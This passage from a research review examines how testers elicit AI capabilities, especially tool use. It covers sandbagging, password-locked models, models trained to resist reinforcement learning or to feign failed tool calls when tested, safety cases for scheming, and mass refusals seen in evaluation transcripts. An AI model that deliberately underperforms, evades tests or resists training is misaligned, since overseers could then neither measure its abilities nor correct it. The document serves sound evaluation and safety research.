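1. A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring the ability out.
2. More training, a new harness or a new way of interacting can make a model succeed at a task it used to fail, as with GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on a cybersecurity test.
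3. No principled method tells testers whether they have brought out everything a model can do.
4. A failure is therefore not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is missing.

They add that models can learn from the text they read during a task. A model that fails separate tests of the skills a task requires might still learn those skills while working on the whole task.

The experiments on prompts, harnesses and token budgets support the first two steps. The weakest link is between the third and the fourth. Testers need to know how often their methods would miss an ability that a model has, but they don't need to know that they have found the model's best possible performance. Suppose fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) brings out a skill in 95% of the models that have it, and never in those that don't. A tester who starts out 50% sure that a model has the skill should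 be only about 5% sure if fine-tuning fails to bring it out. If fine-tuning works in only 60% of the models that have the skill, the tester should still be about 29% sure. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can justify a success rate such as 95% or 60%.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could, in principle, show that people can't misuse a model in a certain way. The testers would have to be better than any attacker at finding what the model can do. They may have advantages, such as being allowed to fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. But if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), attackers have the same advantages. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about testing a model that pursues its own goals, since it might use abilities that no tester had discovered.

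The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially when testers have limited access or resources. It adds that a model's access to tools can significantly change what testers find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, states that current tests are "not yet sufficient" to rule out a given harmful ability. This claim is weaker than Barnett and Thiergart's because it leaves open whether better tests could rule one out.

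The International AI Safety Report also lists tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, including mathematics problems that require novel insight. Newer models have since solved such problems, which shows how quickly a claim about what "AI" can't do may become outdated. A claim about a particular model lasts longer, and the newer results don't prove that the models of early 2026 could have solved those problems.

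### The case that elicitation can bound risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* has the more modest goal of finding a limit on what particular models will do in a particular setting, as long as neither changes. When someone invents a better harness or training method, the developer repeats the test. This answers much of the second step in Barnett and Thiergart's argument if the developer keeps control of the model. If the weights are public, the developer can't limit what people do with them after the next test.

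The post treats two sources of risk separately. One is people who try to get dangerous work out of a model. To estimate what these people could achieve, a developer can hire testers who have more skill and time than they do. For instance, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the likely lone-wolf terrorists combined.

The other source is the model itself, which might do better in real use than in the test. It might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Fine-tuning on the task can remove sandbagging, but only under certain conditions.

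| Condition | What can break it |
|---|---|
| If the model sandbags on the test, it also sandbags on the training tasks | There are too few training tasks, or they differ from the test |
| Training penalizes underperformance | Graders can't recognize the model's best work, or human demonstrations use methods that don't suit the model |
| Training removes the underperformance it penalizes | There are too few demonstrations, training can't reach the ability, or the model resists training |

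The first condition can fail even if the developer divides the tasks at random. If five of ten tasks are used for training and five for testing, a model might sandbag on just one, and that one might end up in the test. A model might also recognize that a person wrote the demonstrations. It could then imitate them during training and go back to sandbagging when it continues its own text.

Training on human demonstrations can also limit a model's performance. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the humans might therefore do worse than one that used its own approach.

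Redwood Research doubted that the models of the time could sandbag selectively. If they couldn't, prompting would have been a sufficient test in many cases. More recent experiments make it risky to assume that models can't sandbag selectively.

### Inability arguments and their assumptions

Developers use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to justify the claim that a system is safe enough for a given use. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe one kind as an inability argument. It claims that a system couldn't do something harmful even if nobody tried to stop it. They write that developers had mainly relied on such arguments until then. An inability argument based on tests needs four assumptions:

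- The developer has identified every ability that could lead to the harm.
- The tests cover all of those abilities, or failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tests are realistic enough to predict what the system will do in use.
- Elicitation brings the model close to its limit, or the developer can estimate how far below the limit it remains.

Barnett and Thiergart consider the last assumption impossible to verify. It also requires evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of sandbagging, that monitoring would catch it, or that training has prevented it. The first argument is circular when the test is meant to measure the skills that sandbagging requires.

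Balesni and colleagues give an example in which training hides an ability. A model might solve physics problems best by writing a simulation. If all its training examples derive the answer mathematically, it will probably write fewer simulations and score worse. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on demonstrations that don't use tools could make it look less able to use them.

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asked whether the test results were more likely if the company's claims were true than if they were false, which is the comparison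 a likelihood ratio makes.

The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on Google DeepMind's own tests, but only weakly supported it for real use. The company had not ruled out sandbagging or specified whether the "model" included tools, memory or context built up over time. The reviewers applied the standards for a decision to deploy a system, though it was unclear whether the company had used the safety case for that or only for research.

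A claim that a model lacks an ability is hard to interpret unless the testers report how they tried to elicit that ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without this information, a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test configuration.

### Hiding a skill on purpose

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by hiding a skill in a model and trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In most experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could tell how much of the skill they had recovered.

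The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the first three, which have long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because each answer contains so little information. The models never fully recovered their ability to explain errors in code, perhaps because they couldn't imitate the demonstrations well.

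Training on one type of problem usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject the researchers had not locked was not very effective. This fits Redwood Research's first condition, that the model must underperform on the training tasks too.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often remained far below their own scores with the password. This is a problem when testing a model that may be better than anyone who could write demonstrations for it.

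If testers can't write good answers but can recognize them, they can use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training reinforces its successful attempts. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the model generate 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in writing code and explaining errors, as long as the locked model's answers were good enough to begin with. It worked less well on mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that training had few correct solutions to reinforce. It failed when the researchers had locked the model to produce random text.

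Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real hidden abilities may be harder to recover, for three main reasons:

- A password is a simple rule, while a real model's reasons for underperforming could be much more complicated.
- The weak answers came from a model that had learned to attempt the task, so reinforcement learning had something to work with.
- The researchers had just trained the strong models to do the task well, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring back.

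They tested part of this concern with tiny models that learned the lock from the start instead of having it added later. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small. The main experiments also can't show how much a model would gain from tools, because the only skills hidden were ones a prompt could bring out.

### Models that are harder to unlock

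*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning was generally the most effective way to elicit hidden skills from password-locked models. Two later experiments made the problem harder.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest at AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills. The other three did not, but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers. A second team had 160 person-hours to find which models were hiding skills by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' activations. It classified one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

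A single correct demonstration of a task brought out the hidden skill in both sandbagging models. Detecting sandbagging was harder than removing it because honest models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 percentage points on a set of science questions. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do after training doesn't need to know why it improved.

The sandbagger the testers missed, called Oak, is the most relevant to tool use. It hid its skill only on a set of hacking challenges, often by making tool calls that failed. The testers noticed the failed calls, but a weaker model that wasn't sandbagging failed in similar ways. The testers ran out of time to train the models on tasks with tools, and training Oak on other tasks didn't help.

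After the contest, the researchers trained Oak on one successful run of a hacking challenge, and its score rose by 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the training probably taught Oak something new as well as revealing what it could already do. That is acceptable for a safety test, where it's better to overestimate a dangerous ability than to miss it. But a high score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had the whole skill beforehand.

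Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning. One had a search tool for answering biology questions, but when a tag marked the prompt as a test, it searched for vague, loosely related topics. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers and for using the tool properly. It began searching more often, which would have looked like progress to a tester who counted tool calls. But its accuracy improved only on the untagged questions and fell on the tagged ones.

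Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked where reinforcement learning had failed, raising the model's accuracy on the tagged questions from 80.0% to 98.0% after ten training steps. Jang and colleagues had 2,560 demonstrations, half of them with the tag, and acknowledge that testers may not have such examples for the abilities that worry them most. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a related problem in safety work, such as checking code for security flaws. The only available check may be a human reviewer or a weaker model, so a tester might have no reliable answers to train on.

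The two studies that used reinforcement learning conflict less than they first appear to. In both, training worked when the model produced enough good attempts to reinforce and failed when it didn't. When training failed, Greenblatt and colleagues' models produced too few good attempts because they were imitating a model that was bad at the task, while Jang and colleagues' models had learned to avoid good attempts.

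All these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. The evidence on ordinary models is more limited. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about how that training works. They did so more often when they discovered this information in their environment than when researchers told them directly. But their inclination to act on such a plan lagged behind their ability to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues think today's models, unless trained to sandbag, probably couldn't do it without reliably risking detection, but they don't offer this as a strong assurance.

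### Which kinds of tool use can testers rule out?

Some inabilities can be shown without testing the model. Balesni and colleagues note that GPT-2's design and training data are enough to show that it can't process audio. A model also can't fetch a web page, however capable it is, if its harness has no way to reach the internet. This reasoning only works if the harness is really closed, because a model with a command line and internet access may be able to install a tool that nobody gave it, as in the chemistry run.

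It is easy to test whether a model can write a valid tool call. The tester can first require a call, then fine-tune the model on correct examples if it fails. Software can check each attempt in a fraction of a second, and examples are easy to produce. In the password experiments, even the task that needed the most demonstrations took only a few hundred. If the model still can't write valid calls for new requests, and the same training works on a similar model, the tester has strong evidence that the first model can't learn that format with a modest amount of training. If the model succeeds after fine-tuning, it may have learned the format from the examples, but in that case its original failure was a minor obstacle to using tools.

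Testing whether a model can use a tool well takes more work, because a valid call can still contain a useless search. Testers need demonstrations of whole tasks, including reading the results and handling failed calls. The experiments with Oak and the search tool suggest that such demonstrations can reveal a hidden skill, but training on unrelated tasks may not.

Barnett and Thiergart's argument is much stronger for a task that takes a person a month. Each human demonstration would take a month to produce. Each attempt by the model would use about 240 million tokens, assuming 160 working hours in a month and the rate used earlier for cyber tasks, 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. Greenblatt and colleagues' procedure makes 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total, which would use about 7.7 trillion tokens. The real number could be far higher or lower, but few testers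 could afford anything close to 7.7 trillion.

Even with more money, fine-tuning might fail to bring out an ability that a model has. Demonstrations show a model what to do next in someone else's work, but over a long task its own actions may lead to situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Redwood Research also suggests that a model might learn to do month-long tasks by extending what it learned from shorter ones, even if developers had no effective way to train it on month-long tasks directly.

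Testers can instead divide a month-long task into parts and test each one. If the model repeatedly fails at an essential part, even after fine-tuning, that is good evidence that it would fail at the whole task. But a tester who stops after a day can't rule out that the model would find a way around that part, or learn the missing skill from its own mistakes in the second week.

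## How should a test be run and reported so that its result can be interpreted?

Few people who wonder whether a model can run code or open web pages need to rule out a hidden skill or test a month-long task. They need to know whether a tool was missing, whether the model didn't choose to use it, or whether the model couldn't. A short series of comparisons can usually tell these apart:

1. Write down the claim to be tested, including the tool, the kind of task and what will count as tool use.
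2. Connect the tool in the model's native call format, force one call, and check in the harness log that the tool ran and returned a result.
3. Choose tasks that the model can't do without the tool, and run them once with no tool connected.
4. Connect the tool and run the same tasks with a neutral request, which doesn't mention the tool, and with an explicit one, which tells the model to use it.
5. Raise the step and token limits until the score stops rising.
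6. Repeat the test with different prompts, and more than once with each.
7. Read the transcripts, especially those of failed runs, and repair any faults in the test.
8. Report the result and settings for every condition.

The forced call takes little effort and can keep a tester from misreading later results. If it fails, the tester should try another model that already works with the same tool. If that model fails too, the fault is probably in the connection or the harness. In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR recommends checking the whole procedure in a similar way, by running it on a reference model and seeing whether the score is about what one would expect.

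Step 3 can use the random strings and long calculations that prove a tool ran. If the model gets some of them right with no tool connected, the answers have leaked or the tasks are too easy, and the tester should replace those tasks.

AISI gives its researchers a checklist for elicitation experiments. They set a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, and run a pilot study. The checklist also covers finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools appropriately, and trying every prompting technique that might raise the score. Researchers report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed approaches. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

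Someone who keeps rewording a prompt until the model does well will overestimate how well it does on new tasks. To prevent this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. Testers explore with two to five tasks, adjust prompts and settings on 70% to 80%, and save the other 20% to 30% for the final run. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It formally excludes tests of agents, but many of its practices also apply to them.

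Those percentages don't suit a small test. With 40 tasks, they would leave about nine for the final run, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of 72%. A better approach would be to write extra tasks for adjusting the prompts and keep all 40 for the final run.

### An invented example with 40 tasks

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find information on the web (the numbers here are invented). The tester first uses a forced call to confirm that the tool works, then gives the model 40 tasks. Each task gives the address of a new web page and asks for a random code that the model can reach only by following a chain of up to 15 links. A task counts as showing tool use if the harness log records that the tool fetched the last page and the model's answer contains the right code.

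| Condition | Tasks with tool use | 95% confidence interval | What the number supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool connected | 0 of 40 | not applicable | The scoring doesn't credit made-up codes | Any claim about the model's ability |
| Neutral request, 10 steps | 6 of 40 | 7–29% | The model can use the tool, and does so on about 15% of requests like these | That it can't do the other 34 |
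| Explicit request, 10 steps | 31 of 40 | 62–88% | The model can do most of the tasks | That it will use the tool without being told to |
| Explicit request, 40 steps | 37 of 40 | 80–97% | The model can do nearly all of them when it has enough steps | That the last three are beyond it |

The run without a tool was certain to log zero fetches, because there was no tool to make one. The model's answers in that run are still useful. If it had given any correct codes, the tester would have known that the codes had leaked.

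With the neutral request, a tester who tried one of the 40 tasks at random would have had an 85% chance of seeing no tool use. When told to use the tool, the model used it on 25 more tasks. That increase is far too large to be luck, so most of the earlier failures didn't come from a lack of ability. Some may not have come from a low propensity to use the tool either. If the tool's description was unclear, the explicit request may have helped by telling the model what the tool was for.

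The gain from the larger step limit is less certain. If it added six tasks and lost none, a change at least that one-sided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it added seven and lost one, the figure would be about 7%. The logs can provide more direct evidence. If the failed runs stopped at step 10 while the model was still following links, the limit caused those failures. The tester should also check whether any of the last three failures reached 40 steps, since an even higher limit might raise the score further.

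### Which failures count against the model?

Suppose the transcripts show a different reason for each of the last three failures. In one run, the web server timed out. In another, the model wrote that it couldn't use the internet. In the third, it reached the right page but gave a code from an earlier one. METR's guidelines sort such failures into three categories.

| Category | Meaning | Examples from METR | What the tester does |
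|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works for almost any task | Claiming to be unable to use the internet; describing what a task would involve instead of doing it; using only a few of the available tools when they suit the task poorly; faulty tools | Fixes it, even in the final run |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept; struggling to use information from earlier in the run | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, then counts any that remain in the final run |
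| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for these tasks but may cause problems on others | Guessing instead of looking something up; doing arithmetic without code; using one tool too often | Either treats it as spurious, or fixes it on practice tasks and counts what remains |

A tester can deal with a spurious failure by repairing the fault and running the task again, correcting the mistake and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. In the example, the timeout and the false denial are spurious, while the wrong code is probably a real failure. If both repairs worked, the score would be 39 out of 40. The tester should also report the original 37, so readers can see how much the repairs added.

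Spurious failures can be hard to tell from tradeoffs. METR treats failures that come from a model's habits as spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct them, and if they recur mostly in the same direction. Mistral's model did not search in any of Wu and colleagues' 500 requests, and by this standard that failure looks spurious. Qwen3-8B used a calculator too often and searched too rarely, which looks more like a tradeoff, because an instruction to use tools more would improve its searching but worsen its calculator use.

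How to treat a failure also depends on the purpose of the test. METR wrote its guidelines for measuring dangerous abilities, where a determined user might get past a refusal or build a better harness. Someone choosing a product for an office has less reason to excuse a false "I can't use the internet", because the staff will get the same reply.

Repairing failures after seeing the results also lets testers raise a score. METR therefore asks for a written explanation of every failed run, which an outsider can check against the transcripts. Bugs can create false successes too, for instance when the scoring code accepts a wrong answer. METR is stricter about correcting those, because a developer could otherwise make a model look safer by dismissing its successes. It recommends changing and rerunning a task only if the code has a clear bug or the task has become significantly easier for people.

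The evidence for these categories is limited. METR hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as described, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### What AISI found in its transcripts

AISI's experience shows how badly scores can mislead without this step. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (AISI, 2025) examined 6,390 runs in which nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks. The models, which AISI didn't name, were released between February 2024 and May 2025. They worked in a ReAct harness with a command line, Python, two tools for analysing programs and a tool for submitting answers.

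One model, labelled B4, barely attempted many of its tasks. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered these refusals through the submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 runs. Counting only tool calls would make B4 look unusually active, and a reader who saw only its score would mistake the refusals for failures of skill.

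Other models gave up more gradually. When a model replied without a tool call, the harness automatically prompted it to continue. Models B1, B2 and B3 made a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, although they had called every tool at least once. On ten unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of their messages contained claims that the task was impossible, requests for more information or instructions for the user. Some settings also didn't work as intended. AISI set reasoning to "high", but one developer's reasoning models hardly used any reasoning.

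The researchers used several methods because each one can miss things. They read a sample of transcripts, counted messages and tool calls, searched for phrases, and had GPT-4.1 look for particular statements. GPT-4.1 found almost no problems in B5, one developer's newest model, on the 20 tasks it checked. But a phrase search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's transcripts. Both results can be right because GPT-4.1 checked only those 20 tasks and measured the share of messages affected rather than the share of runs. A tester who relied on GPT-4.1 alone would have missed the warnings.

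AISI couldn't tell from these data how many more tasks the models would have solved without the refusals and missed tool calls. It would have had to fix those problems and rerun the tests. It recommends that researchers check their results by more than one method, look for evidence against them, and publish what they find. AISI has since worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a free tool for analysing transcripts.

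Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too high. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the center used AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its tests. Checking for cheating is especially important in a test of web access, because a model that can search the web might find a benchmark's answers there.

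### What METR does now

METR has continued to use several practices from its 2024 guidelines. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026), it checked whether its own general-purpose harnesses were limiting models' performance. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct harness with the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in a harness called Triframe with the same model in OpenAI's Codex. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out.

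METR then looked for tasks on which the companies' harnesses did much worse than its own and read those transcripts. Some runs had failed because the scoring code rejected correct answers that contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also used a language model to scan every run for cheating and had a person review the runs the model flagged.

Neither company's harness clearly beat the one it was compared with. When METR resampled its data many times to see how much the result depended on chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR had looked for faults only where the companies' harnesses did badly. That should have favoured those harnesses, so it can't explain why they did no better. The result covers only two models, but it shows that a more elaborate harness doesn't always raise a score. People usually supervise Claude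 Code and Codex as they work, whereas METR's tests run unsupervised.

The transcripts suggested how this might matter. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist. This resembles a spurious failure on METR's 2024 list, in which a model assumes that a person is doing part of the task. On a task with a limited number of queries, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes used most of them on a script that ran but didn't print the results, so the model learned nothing from those queries.

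Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code hadn't levelled off at METR's limit of 8 million tokens, so METR also tried a limit of 32 million. METR's preliminary estimate barely changed, so the token limit is unlikely to explain the result.

Testing is still difficult even with such checks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, has a separate section on robustness checks, and its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

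### What should a report include?

"The model can't browse the web" leaves out almost everything a reader needs. For the invented example, a tester could write:

> In November 2026, we gave model X (exact version, from provider Y) 40 tasks that required following links on new web pages. With a limit of 10 steps, it completed 6 when we didn't mention the web tool and 31 when we told it to use the tool. With a limit of 40 steps, it completed 37.

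The full report should add the exact prompts, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the harness and its version, the reasoning setting, the token limit and the number of attempts per task. It should also explain how the tester scored the answers, how many runs reached a limit, and which failures the tester repaired. The International Network advises keeping complete logs of what the model read, wrote and did. It also advises naming the company that runs the model, because companies can offer the same model with different limits on how much text it can read or in a compressed form that performs worse.

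Academic papers rarely provide this much detail. Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and science. The full text was available for 4,766 of them.

| What the paper stated | Share of full-text papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
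| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| When they ran the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18% |

Despite these gaps, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. The share of papers that gave every applicable setting rose slowly, from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. *Frontier Lag* also cites an earlier review by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of those papers, 96.9% gave the model's version but only 6.3% mentioned web access.

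The tested models were often old as well. The median paper used a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on an index from the research group Epoch AI. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that index. But most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

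These figures measure only what researchers reported. Many of the papers that don't mention tools may have tested models that had none, and the audit can't show how many conclusions would change in a better test. It also didn't find that the models in papers with negative conclusions were further behind than those in papers with positive ones. Its clearest result for tool use is that readers usually can't tell which conditions a negative finding applies to.

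Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI and would have journals reject any paper that omits the exact model version, the level of capability the paper claims to represent, or whether reasoning was on. Tool use is on the checklist, but omitting it isn't grounds for rejection. It should be for claims about running code or opening web pages, because a paper could meet the three requirements without stating whether the model had web access.

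### What does the EU require?

Developers of the most powerful models who sign the European Union's Code of Practice commit to testing them thoroughly before release and to setting limits on acceptable risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that those limits must include safety margins for under-elicitation, where tests fail to bring out all of a model's abilities. A developer that follows the Code therefore can't simply treat a low score as the most a model can do. According to the International Network, the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect real conditions.

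Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. In Starace's experiment, changing the harness moved a model's score on the same questions by 6 to 28 points, so a margin that suits one model could be far too small for another.

The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Code doesn't cover academics who test someone else's model or people who post a screenshot of a chat.

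### How much testing is enough?

Even METR, which specializes in testing models, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its measurements of new models or cause it to skip some entirely. AISI points out that limits on steps and tokens keep tests affordable, but they can also hide what a model can do. The International Network says it is an open question which practices testers with few resources should prioritize.

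Testers can reasonably start with the checks that reveal the most for the time and money they take. A forced call takes one request. Reading five failed transcripts takes perhaps an hour and may explain the other failures. Searching thousands of transcripts for a phrase costs almost nothing, while AISI paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 long transcripts for one statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100 per statement, or less if the others were shorter. Runs with large token budgets should usually come last, and only if earlier runs are reaching the limit or the score is still rising.

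The amount of testing also depends on the claim. To show that a model can open a web page, one successful call in the harness log and a correct answer are enough. To estimate how often it does so in ordinary use, the tester needs many different neutral requests but not a forced call or a huge budget. To support a claim that the model can't open web pages, the tester needs the whole procedure, and probably fine-tuning as well.

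Chat users can't follow every step, but they can run a useful version of the test in about ten minutes. They can check that the search or code feature is on, then ask for a value that the model can't guess. They can start with a neutral request and then make an explicit one, each in a new chat. If neither works, they can try a few different wordings. They should report the product, model name, date, settings and exact prompts along with the result.
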